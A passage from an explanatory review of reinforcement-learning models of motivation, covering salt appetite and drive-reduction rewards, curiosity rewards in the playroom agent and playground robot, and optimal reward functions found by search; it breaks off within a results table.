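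However, the formula leaves a lot for the modeller to decide. Zhang and colleagues use addition when a reward changes sign and multiplication in most other cases, so the modeller has to know whether the sign will change before choosing between them. They also don't derive κ from the amount of salt in the body. And κ has to be specific to each appetite, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. The animal therefore needs to know that this lever predicts salt, and a stored value of −1 doesn't include that information.

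### Making bodily state an input

Another repair is to include the body's condition among the inputs to the value function. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) replace the Q(s, a) of ordinary Q-learning with Q(s, a, μ), where μ (mu) is a list of numbers for the agent's current needs. In their simplest example, the reward from salt is μ × r, with μ = −1 for a normal animal and μ = +1 for one on a salt-free diet. If r is 1, the salt is worth −1 to the normal animal and +1 to the salt-deprived one.

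The researchers tested this in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, which provided water, food, sleep and work. The need for each resource grew by 1 per step, up to a limit, and returned to 0 when the agent entered that room. If the limit is high, an agent that stays in one room earns an average of 1/2 per step, and one that alternates between two neighbouring rooms earns 1. Touring all four rooms earns 10/3, because each need has time to build up. The researchers trained 41 networks with different limits. Networks that received the needs as an input learned to tour the rooms when the limit was high. When they withheld this input, only one of the 41 networks learned to tour, although touring was the best strategy in about three quarters of the cases.

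This repair could explain Mollenauer's result, if rats had already learned from ordinary meals how much food is worth at different levels of hunger. But it doesn't by itself explain the rats' behaviour towards the salt lever. As Dayan observes, bodily state as an input can affect behaviour only through learning, and the rats had never been salt-deficient. A table of values would have no entry for that condition. A neural network would produce a value, but its training would give no reason to expect that value to be correct.

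A designer can avoid this problem by building the multiplication into the agent. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) defines motivation as the desired level of a resource minus its current level, and approximates the usefulness of an outcome as motivation × reward. If the desired level of salt is 5 units and a rat has 3, its motivation is 2, so a pulse that supplies 1 unit is worth 2 × 1 = 2. The rat doesn't need to have been at 3 units before, provided it has learned that the lever predicts a pulse of salt.

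But in their model, motivation also scales learning, so a rat that already has enough salt learns almost nothing about the cue. They base this on dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. When rats trained while they had enough salt later became deficient, their dopamine neurons responded to the salt itself but not to the cue, as if the rats had never been trained. This is hard to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's rats, which learned about the lever while they had enough salt and approached it as soon as they became deficient. Rats may store the link between cue and taste somewhere that these dopamine responses do not reflect.

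### Planning with a model

An agent with a world model learns that the lever leads to a salty taste, not only that the lever is bad, and it works out the value of that taste when it sees the lever. Dayan and Berridge argue that the salt experiment requires something like this, because the rats must have remembered what the outcome was and not just its value.

This kind of planning also fits the second incentive-learning experiment. A rat that knows its first action eventually leads to a pellet can combine this with what it has just learned about eating pellets on a full stomach. It can then perform the action less often without ever having had a bad result from it.

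But a world model can't predict the value of salt without a value for salt to look up. Dayan and Berridge describe planning as a search through a tree of possible futures, with an estimated value at each leaf. All the rats' memories of intense saltiness were unpleasant, so their trees had no leaf for pleasant saltiness. A planner that relied on those memories would still avoid the lever. The rat also needs a way to evaluate a taste in a bodily state it has never experienced.

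This need not involve much foresight. Pavlov suggested that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory brain regions as the outcome it predicts. If the lever evokes something like the taste of salt, whatever brain process makes salt attractive to a salt-deficient animal can make the lever attractive too. Dayan and Berridge consider this one of the simplest forms of prediction with a model. They note that the animal doesn't mistake the cue for the outcome. For example, when a hungry rat learns that another rat's arrival predicts food, it approaches and grooms the other rat but doesn't try to eat it.

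### Reward as a fall in drive

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, uses Hull's idea of drive reduction to calculate how rewarding an outcome is. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give its two formulas:

d(x) = (Σ |xᵢ* − xᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward signal = d(state before) − d(state after)

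Here xᵢ is the current level of a bodily variable such as salt or water, and xᵢ* is its set point, the level at which the body works best. The exponents n and m determine how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. With one variable and n = m, drive is the gap between the current level and the set point.

For example, a rat might have a salt set point of 5 and receive pulses that supply 1 unit each. If it has 5 units, a pulse takes it to 6, so its drive rises from 0 to 1 and the reward signal is −1. If it has only 3 units, a pulse takes it to 4, so its drive falls from 2 to 1 and the reward signal is +1. The set point and the salt already in the body are enough to produce this reversal, without choosing a value for κ. If drive is instead the square of the gap between the rat's salt level and its set point, the reward signal is 4 − 1 = 3 for a rat with 3 units but only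 1 − 0 = 1 for a rat with 4, so the pulse is more rewarding to the more deficient rat.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising these discounted rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted distance from the set points over time. Discounting is essential because, without it, the falls and rises in drive add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so every route to the set point earns the same total, however long the animal spends in a bad condition. With discounting, an earlier fall in drive counts for more.

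This theory specifies how rewarding the salt will be, but an agent may still not anticipate that reward. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated salt appetite in an agent that could take in salt or do nothing, with a set point of 50 and a starting level of 0. After about 20 trials, the agent almost always chose salt. It passed the set point after about 80 trials, and salt then became a punishment, so the agent learned to do nothing. By around trial 140, it had lost enough salt for the cycle to start again. The agent's stored values for the two actions did not depend on its salt level, so each change in behaviour required new rewards or punishments. Such an agent would not approach the salt lever on its first appearance.

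Uchida and colleagues provide part of the solution elsewhere in the same model. To explain why a salty taste reduces a deficient mouse's salt intake but salt delivered straight to the stomach doesn't, they calculate reward from the change in the body that a taste predicts. If a lever can evoke the expected taste, the agent can calculate this reward before it receives any salt. With 3 units of salt in its body and an expected pulse of 1, it calculates a value of +1 and approaches the lever. This version explains the salt lever, but it combines a homeostatic reward function with a prediction of what the lever leads to. The same combination works for the alley, where food would reduce a well-fed rat's drive very little.

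### Why some rats have to taste first

If rats can calculate the value of salt in a new condition, it is puzzling that they can't do the same for sugar water when they are thirsty. A plausible explanation is that the brain's inborn system for evaluating food and drink receives only some of the animal's predictions. This system detects thirst and salt levels, and it doesn't need to learn that salt is good for a deficient animal. But the animal's knowledge of what its actions lead to is learned and stored in a different system. A strong expectation of an imminent taste reaches the inborn system, but the thought of a drink several actions away may not. The rat then relies on a learned estimate of the drink's value, which stays out of date until it tries the drink while thirsty.

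Dayan's 2001 model has this kind of division between a hard-wired evaluator, which responds to the animal's current needs, and a learned route, which predicts reward from past experience. The shorter the delay between a cue and its outcome, the more the hard-wired evaluator contributes to the cue's value. This fits the two-action experiment, in which a change in hunger immediately affected the action closest to the food but not the one before it. In 1992, Balleine had seen the same pattern in rats trained while hungry and tested well fed. They kept pressing a lever that gave access to food but rarely opened the flap to get at it.

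Zhang and colleagues' formula has a similar property because κ changes only the immediate reward, not the stored value of later states. A cue or action several steps from the food would therefore keep its old value.

Dayan and Berridge instead emphasise the contrast between responding to a cue and choosing an action for its consequences. They suggest that planning an action may depend on remembered enjoyment, which the animal has to update by tasting. The two explanations are hard to separate because in these experiments the cue was close to its outcome, while the actions that failed to change were further away. Flap opening is an action and changed at once, which favours the explanation based on distance, but the flap may also have acted as a cue for food. Repeating the salt experiment with a longer gap between lever and salt would help. If distance matters, salt-deficient rats should be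 less attracted to the lever than they were with the shorter gap.

### How hard to work

Mollenauer measured how fast rats ran, and none of the repairs so far explains speed. Standard reinforcement learning tells an agent which action to choose but, as Dayan notes, has no account of how quickly or forcefully to perform it. Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Daphna Joel and Dayan supplied one in 2007 by letting the agent choose how long to take over each action. Acting quickly costs effort, while acting slowly delays all later rewards. If an action takes τ seconds, its cost is:

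cost = c/τ + R × τ

Here c measures how tiring it is to hurry, and R is the average reward per second. The second term is the reward the animal could expect to earn in the same time. When the timing of the action doesn't affect how much it earns, the best τ is √(c/R). For example, if c is 4 and R is 1, the best time is 2 seconds, and if R falls to 0.25, the best time rises to 4 seconds.

Hunger makes food more rewarding, which raises R and makes it worthwhile to run faster. But Mollenauer's rats slowed immediately, and R can explain this only if it falls as soon as a rat is well fed. An average calculated only from past rewards would fall gradually, so the estimate, like the stored-value agent, needs some direct information about hunger.

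The model also predicts that a higher average reward will speed up everything an animal does, including actions unrelated to the need. Rats do sometimes speed up this way, and Dayan describes experiments in which animals working for one reward worked faster when they saw a cue for a different one. But a general increase in energy can't explain how the salt-deficient rats responded to the salt lever, because they didn't become more interested in the other two levers. Their need affected what they approached as well as how vigorously they acted.

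### Whether an extra variable is needed

All three experiments are compatible with a theory that explains motivation by a reward *function*, if the function can depend on the body's condition, as Barto's can. In such a theory, the rat is pursuing reward both when it avoids the lever and when it later approaches it.

The salt experiment rules out explaining the change in the rats' wants by reward signals alone. The rats received no salt during the test, so no signal from the salt could have taught them its new value. They needed information about their bodies, a memory of what the lever predicted and a way to evaluate that outcome in advance. A Q-learning agent normally receives only the numbers its reward function produces and has no access to the function itself. Giving it that access would change the agent substantially, even if its goal were still to maximise reward.

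Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that an animal can "want" something more than it expects to like it. They therefore keep κ separate from learned values, with what they call a "firewall" between motivation and learning. Their main example is addiction, where a person may crave a drug without expecting much pleasure from it. If they are right, an animal's choices can depart from its own predictions of reward, and motivation depends on κ as well as on learned values.

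The salt experiment can't settle this, because "wanting" and "liking" changed together. Over 80% of the rats made the facial movements of enjoyment when they saw the salt lever. An amphetamine experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe provides better evidence. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Amphetamine, and lasting brain changes from earlier doses, increased neurons' responses to the second cue, which came just before the sugar, without a matching increase for the first cue or the sugar itself. The multiplicative formula predicts this pattern. With a sugar reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, "wanting" for the second cue doubles from 1 to 2, while for the first it stays at 0.9. The result supports a separate variable for "wanting", although it depends on inferring "wanting" and "liking" from the firing of neurons in one part of the brain.

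## A playroom agent and a playground robot rewarded for learning

A reward function for hunger or salt deficiency can depend on the state of the body. Curiosity doesn't arise from a bodily deficit like these, so a curious agent's reward function has to depend on what the agent has learned. Two systems from the 2000s show how this can work. A simulated agent in a playroom receives a reward when its predictions fail, and a robot dog on a baby's play mat acts where its predictions are improving fastest.

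### Skills in the playroom

Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and can use an object only when its eye and hand are both on it. Pressing the blue block starts music and pressing the red one stops it, but both blocks look grey when the light is off. A kicked ball rolls to the marker, and the bell rings if the ball hits it. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing.

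Making the monkey cry takes 14 steps. The agent has to turn on the light to find the blue block, start the music, go back and turn off the light, put the marker on the bell and kick the ball. An agent acting at random will very rarely do all of this in order, but one that can already work the light, the music and the bell only has to combine those skills.

Singh and colleagues represent each skill as an option, which has three parts: a policy for choosing actions, a set of states in which the agent can start the option, and a condition for stopping. The light-on option, for example, stops when the light comes on. The policy responds to the state at every step, so an option's sequence of movements isn't fixed. One option can also use another as if it were a single action. For each option, the agent learns a model that predicts where it will end up from a given starting state.

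The designers specified that changes in light and sound are "salient", but they did not write a list of options. The agent creates a new option, with an almost empty model, the first time each salient event happens. After each step, the agent updates every option that could have chosen the action it just took, even if it was following a different option, so a single step can improve several options at once.

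### A reward for surprise

When a salient event happens, the agent receives an intrinsic reward:

intrinsic reward = τ × [1 − P(new state | old state)]

P is roughly the option model's predicted probability of ending in the new state, and τ (tau) is a constant. If τ is 1 and P is 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If practice has raised P to 0.95, the reward is 0.05. The agent gets no intrinsic reward on steps without a salient event.

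The agent adds this reward to any task reward and uses the total to update the value function that guides its overall behaviour. After a few surprises at the light switch, the actions that led there have a higher value, so the agent repeats them. Repetition improves both the option's policy and its model. As the model gets better at predicting the event, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on to something else, which Singh and colleagues describe as getting "bored". The reward returns if the same event happens in an unfamiliar state, where the model still predicts badly.

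The reward for surprise affects only how often the agent practises. The light-on option learns from whether the light came on, which acts as a pseudo-reward for that skill.

The agent first learned to turn the light on and off, and repeated both many times before moving on. The last skill it learned was making the monkey cry, which took few rewards because it already had the component skills. It kept using the light switch long after the reward for doing so had faded, because it needed the light to find the blocks.

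In a second test, the researchers gave a task reward only when the monkey cried out. They compared an agent that received only this reward with one that also received the reward for surprise. Over 100 repetitions, the agent with both rewards took clearly fewer steps on average between one cry and the next.

This result depends partly on the choice of salient events. The monkey task consists of changes in light and sound, which are the events the designers had marked as salient. If the task had been to line up the two blocks, the agent would have created no option for moving them, and its other skills might have helped very little. The designers wanted a reward that would work across many tasks. Barto, Singh and Chentanez accept in a companion paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, that some skills learned this way will be useless. They ask only that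 intrinsic reward do a reasonable job of finding good candidates, and expect later tasks to show which skills are worth using.

### Why a reward for error leads to noise

The playroom also suits a reward for surprise because its light and sounds follow rules that the agent can learn. If the lamp instead came on in one of ten colours at random, and the agent could see the colour, even the best model would give each colour a probability of only 0.1. The reward for pressing the switch would then stay at about 0.9, and the agent could keep pressing it forever without learning anything more.

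Jürgen Schmidhuber had found this flaw in his own earlier design, which rewarded an agent in proportion to its world model's errors. He expected errors to draw the agent to unfamiliar situations, where the model would learn and the errors would disappear. But Schmidhuber (1991) explains in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that the errors never disappear in truly random parts of an environment, so the agent keeps going back to them. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) give the example of a television showing static, which would hold such a robot's attention for hours. Other researchers later produced the same behaviour in deep neural networks.

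A small example shows how a different reward avoids the problem. Suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, play with a toy or watch a screen on which one pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for the pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The toy follows a rule, and the robot's error halves with each session of play.

| Activity | Error in sessions 1 to 4 | Total reward for error | Total reward for the fall in error |
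|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| Random pixel | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for its prediction error does best by watching the pixel. If it is instead rewarded for reducing that error, it gets no reward from the pixel or the wall, so it does best by playing with the toy. Once it has learned the toy's rule, the toy stops giving reward too.

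### Schmidhuber's reward for improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 system works on this principle. A second network learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation. The agent's reward is the change in this estimate plus any task reward, and the agent learns what to do by Q-learning.

Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others followed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could improve. However, random exploration is a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't include an agent rewarded for the model's error. It therefore shows that directed exploration helped, but not how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement.

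*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) restates the idea in terms of data compression. An agent that finds a regularity in its observations can store them in fewer bits, and its intrinsic reward is the number of bits it saves. For instance, a record of 1,000 flashes, each red or green, takes 1,000 bits to store. If the agent notices that the colours alternate, it can replace the record with a rule of perhaps 30 bits, for a reward of 970. Further alternating flashes then earn it almost nothing. On this theory, the agent finds a dark room boring because it has already compressed what it sees, and static boring because static can't be compressed.

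Schmidhuber uses the same principle to explain beauty, art, music, jokes and science. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and interesting while the encoding is getting shorter. A mathematician may find an old proof beautiful but no longer interesting. These explanations go far beyond what the 1991 experiment tested. He also deliberately leaves out other sources of pleasure, such as a song's association with a first kiss.

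For the reward to measure learning, the agent has to compare its old and new models on the same data. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, specifies the agent's whole history:

intrinsic reward = bits the old model needs for the history − bits the new model needs for it

Without this condition, an agent could appear to improve just by turning to something easier. But rechecking a lifetime of observations after every step takes too long, so the systems that Schmidhuber and his colleagues built checked only part of the history.

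### How the playground robot measures its progress

A physical robot has a further difficulty, because its sensors never give exactly the same readings twice. If it compares its latest errors with the ones just before, it can be badly misled. A robot that looks at the random pixel and then closes its eyes will see its error fall from 0.25 to 0, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, therefore designed an algorithm that compares errors only across similar situations. They call it Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, and it works as follows:

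1. The robot stores every experience, which consists of its sensor readings, the action it took and what it sensed next.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the robot splits it in two. It cuts along whichever sensor or action setting best separates experiences with different outcomes.
3. Each region has its own predictor. In these experiments, the predictor finds the most similar stored experience and expects the same result.
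4. After each action, the robot adds the squared error of its prediction to a list for that region.
5. To choose its next action, the robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to, and picks the one whose region has recently shown the most learning progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead, so that it can discover progress elsewhere.

Learning progress is the fall in a region's average error:

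LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

ē(t) is the average of the region's latest errors, typically about 25, and ē(t − τ) is the same average τ experiences earlier, with τ typically 15. (This τ is unrelated to the constant in the playroom.) If the average error has fallen from 0.30 to 0.22, learning progress is 0.08. Because τ counts only experiences in that region, the robot compares its errors with its eyes closed to earlier errors with its eyes closed, so closing its eyes no longer earns it a reward.

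Averaging reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. A predictor that copies the most similar experience will guess either 0 or 1 for the random pixel, so its squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With these settings, the measured progress would typically be about 0.1 above or below zero. The pixel could therefore look learnable until more visits corrected the estimate.

The robot also differs from a standard reinforcement learning agent by maximising only its next reward, not the return. Oudeyer and colleagues made this simplification to study the reward without the complications of delayed effects. They note that Q-learning or a similar method could use the same reward, and that a robot would need such a method if it had to go through dull situations to reach interesting ones.

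### From random movement to biting the right toy

The researchers first tried the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot could make sounds, and their pitch determined what the toy did. At some pitches the toy moved at random, at others it jumped to the robot, and at others it stood still. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was impossible when the toy moved at random and easy when it jumped to the robot, because the distance was always close to zero. When the toy stood still, the robot could predict the distance only by learning the effects of its wheel speeds.

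After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, then switched to those that made it stand still. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the distance to the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. In a typical run it was slower at first, because it spent its early time on the easy case, the jumping toy. The robot that followed learning progress also outperformed one that always chose the action with the largest expected error. This comparison supports the argument about noise more directly than Schmidhuber's experiment does.

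In the playground experiment, the team put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash with its leg. The robot could turn its head, bash, or crouch and bite, with five numbers controlling the direction, strength and depth of these movements. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. The robot started with no information that biting works only on an object, or that it had to face a swinging toy to detect its movement.

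Oudeyer and colleagues divide a typical run into five phases. The robot first moved at random, then mostly looked around, seldom at the toys. Next it began to bite and bash, but usually at empty space. In the fourth phase it turned toward the toys but did not match the action to the toy. Finally, although nobody had rewarded it for biting or bashing, it spent periods biting the toy it could bite and bashing the one it could bash. During some of these periods, it directed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

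Because each run took hours, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulation on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot learned to bite the right toy repeatedly in every run, and to bash the other one in 78% of runs. But only 34% of runs followed the full sequence, from looking to misdirected biting and bashing, and then to successful biting and bashing. In some runs, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting. The researchers compare this to infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit while others sit first.

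The robot usually learned its movements in order of difficulty. Looking takes two numbers to specify, biting three and bashing four, so the robot's body strongly affects what it learns first. The engineers also provided the three basic movements, put visual tags on the toys and let everything come to rest before the next action. Learning progress explains when the robot practised each movement and why it eventually stopped, but the robot needed to have movements worth practising.

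### Preferences for moderate complexity

Neither system contains a rule to seek harder activities, yet both moved from easier ones to harder ones. The rats that came to prefer the more complex walls in the figure-eight runway showed a similar pattern. Barto describes Dember and Earl's proposal that an animal prefers stimuli slightly more complex than those it is used to, a level they called the "pacer". Experience with the pacer makes it seem simpler, so the animal comes to prefer still more complex stimuli.

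This is one of several optimal-level theories, which hold that animals and people prefer a moderate amount of novelty, complexity or challenge because too little is boring and too much is confusing or frightening. Barto describes Schmidhuber's compression theory as a modern descendant of these theories.

*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) identifies two weaknesses in the older theories. A "moderate" level of novelty or complexity is hard to define without an arbitrary scale, and there may be nothing to learn from a moderately novel stimulus. For example, an infant at a window can't learn to predict the colour of the next car, however new each colour is. A learner that seeks activities in which it is making progress doesn't need to measure complexity. It will usually end up with moderately difficult activities anyway, because very easy and very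 hard ones offer little room for improvement.

They suggest that human and animal brains may work this way. As evidence of a preference for moderate complexity, they cite experiments by Kidd and colleagues in which infants preferred to look at or listen to stimuli of intermediate complexity. But such results, like Dember and Earl's, fit both accounts. A rat might leave the plain loop because it has stopped learning there, or because it likes a little more complexity than it is used to. A better test would use two equally complex sequences, one with a hidden rule and one without. If learning progress motivates animals, they should stay longer with the sequence they can learn, and lose interest once they have learned it.

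### Whether curiosity serves prediction or control

Schmidhuber and Barto disagree about what such a reward is for. Barto, who draws on White's concept of competence, thinks it serves mainly to build skills for controlling the environment, not to improve predictions. A skilled agent needs models too, but Barto thinks each one need only cover what matters for a particular skill. He is convinced that control mattered more than prediction in the evolution of cognition.

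Barto slightly overstates Schmidhuber's view when he writes that it makes learning to predict the "sole purpose" of intrinsic motivation. Schmidhuber says that a baby's experiments with its fingers and tongue will later make it easier to plan how to escape hunger or heat, and he describes agents that acquire skills in order to improve their models. Both therefore think prediction and control help each other, but they disagree about which comes first. Barto leaves the question open, acknowledging that Schmidhuber would reverse his argument and treat control as a result of trying to predict better.

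The two experiments don't settle the question either. Barto's playroom agent is rewarded for prediction errors, although its designers wanted it to acquire skills. The playground robot is rewarded for improving its predictions, and it learns to bite a toy. Both agents predict the results of their own actions, so learning to predict and learning to control are largely the same for them.

In other situations, a reward for better prediction and a reward for greater skill can encourage different behaviour. A robot could learn to predict a pattern of lights that it cannot change, which would improve its model but give it no new skill. Conversely, a robot that always misses a basket with a ball might already predict every miss correctly. A reward for better prediction would give it no immediate reason to practise, whereas a reward for better aim would.

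In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, monkeys chose between two targets, each with an equal chance of a large or small reward. After the choice, one target showed a pattern that revealed which reward was coming, and the other showed an uninformative pattern. The monkeys soon preferred the informative target, even though the information could not change what they received. In a later study by Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys even gave up some juice for such information.

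This counts against the idea that animals value information only when they can use it right away. But it is compatible with Barto's evolutionary claim. If knowing what was coming usually helped the monkeys' ancestors to act, evolution could have made such knowledge rewarding in itself, even in a laboratory where the monkeys can't use it.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Researchers can also build the emphasis on control into the measure of progress by tracking how often an agent reaches a goal instead of how well it predicts. Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 10% to 30% at stacking blocks, and from 95% to 96% at pushing them. Its progress is 20 percentage points for stacking and 1 for pushing, so it should practise stacking. The robot makes no progress on a goal it always fails to reach, so this measure also steers it away from impossible tasks.

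Moulin-Frier and colleagues applied a similar idea to speech in a 2014 simulation, which Oudeyer and colleagues summarise. A learner with a realistic model of the vocal tract chose between imitating a caretaker's sounds and exploring its own, depending on which had brought more progress. It rarely imitated at first, because the caretaker's sounds were too difficult. It first learned to produce a voice, then varied but unarticulated sounds, and then simple syllables. The caretaker's speech began to influence what it practised only after that. Infants usually go through these stages in the same order.

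Later systems choose among explicit goals. In *CURIOUS* (2019), Colas and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on several types of goal, such as moving its hand to a position or pushing a cube. The agent favoured the types on which its success rate was changing fastest, whether rising or falling. It therefore practised skills it was learning, returned to skills it had begun to forget, and spent less time on goals it could not reach.

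Keeping a separate success rate for each goal becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. *MAGELLAN* (2025), by Gaven and colleagues, addresses this with an agent built on a language model, which receives its goals as written instructions in a text-based world. The system learns to estimate the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal, and measures progress by comparing its current estimate with an older one. Practice on one goal can therefore change the estimates for goals with related meanings, including ones the agent has never tried. Of the methods tested, only this one let the agent master all of a large, changing set of goals.

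In both systems, learning progress determines which goal the agent practises, and a separate reward for reaching that goal trains its policy. Similarly, surprise determined which skill the playroom agent practised, and the event itself trained the skill. The newer agents choose from far more goals, but their designers still defined the set.

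## Reward functions evolved in simulation

The designers of the playroom agent and the playground robot chose what their machines would find rewarding. In animals, natural selection shaped what is rewarding, and it favours whatever leaves more descendants. Yet animals find things other than having descendants rewarding, such as food, play and exploration. In 2006 the economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked, if only successful descendants matter in evolution, "why do people have utility for anything else?"

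In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated the choice of reward function as a search problem. They defined a measure of evolutionary success, gave a simulated animal thousands of different reward functions, and looked at which ones scored highest on that measure.

### The optimal reward problem

An ordinary reward function has two jobs. The agent learns from it, and the designer uses it to judge how well the agent has done. Singh and colleagues gave the second job to a separate fitness function, which scores the agent's whole lifetime, for instance by counting its meals. An optimal reward function is the one whose learner gets the highest fitness on average:

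r* = argmaxᵣ 𝔼_E 𝔼_h [F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and r is any reward function the agent could use. E is an environment drawn from a range of environments, P. The history h is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in E as it learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The two 𝔼s are averages, one over environments and one over chance events within a lifetime.

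Suppose there are two equally likely environments. With one reward function, the agent eats 10 meals in the first environment and 90 in the second, for an average of 50. With another, it eats 60 in each. The second reward function is better on average, even though the first leads to more meals in one of the environments.

The candidate reward functions always include fitness-based ones, which reward the agent only for events that raise its fitness. The optimal reward function therefore can't do worse than these, and the experiments test whether any other candidate does better.

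Singh and colleagues expected that a reward function that has to work in many environments could build in only what those environments have in common, such as an animal's need for water. The agent would have to learn the rest, such as where the water is, during its own life. Although the researchers used evolutionary language, in the 2009 experiments they tried every combination of a coarse set of possible values and did not simulate reproduction or mutation.

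### A reward for drinking

In the first experiment, a Q-learning agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change between lifetimes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step after a drink.

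Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less per step when it was also thirsty.

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but the agent then spent so much time drinking that it ate less.

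A fitness-based agent could in principle learn to drink without the penalty, because its value function would come to reflect that drinking leads to food. With the penalty, an agent doesn't have to discover this in every lifetime.

The reward values also affected how the agent explored. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how an agent behaves early in learning. The agent's initial estimates of the value of each action were all close to zero. If it receives a reward of -0.01 for each step it is hungry, its estimate for any action it tries soon falls below zero, so it switches to actions it hasn't tried. If the reward for being hungry is zero, the estimates don't fall in this way, and the agent has less reason to switch. Singh and colleagues think this is why reward functions that gave a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise did very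 poorly.

### A reward for opening boxes

The second experiment put food in two boxes, again in randomly chosen corners. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat the food only during that step. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step, and a closed box always contains food.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues published the winning reward functions in full in 2010, in a longer paper with Jonathan Sorg:

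| Agent's situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

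In both conditions, a hungry agent gets a higher reward when it opens a box, whether or not it then eats. In the second condition, this kept the agent opening boxes for 10,000 steps when nothing it did could raise its fitness. By the time the food arrived, the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, so it began eating at nearly its full rate. The agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contain food.

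The winning agent also ran back and forth between the boxes, while the fitness-based agent mostly waited beside one. Moving between them worked better because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. As with thirst, the search found a balance. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but the agent then didn't stop to eat.

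This is a fairly good model of play, since the agent handles objects for half its life without getting any food from them. But the researchers chose the closing probability so that the agent would benefit from running between boxes. They also supplied the state of the boxes as something a reward function could respond to, so the search discovered only that opening them was worth rewarding.

### A reward for looking somewhere else

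The third experiment, in the 2010 paper, used a reward that depends on the agent's memory. A bird forages on a three-by-three grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the end of that corridor.

This bird plans with a world model, but the model assumes that what the bird observes now is all there is to know. It takes no account of which corridors the bird has just checked, and it predicts worms in places where the bird found them before. The reward function had two terms:

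reward signal = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action last taken two steps ago scores 0.5 on the second term, and one last taken ten steps ago scores 0.9. Over 10,000 steps the results were:

| Reward function | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not done recently) | Average worms eaten |
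|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

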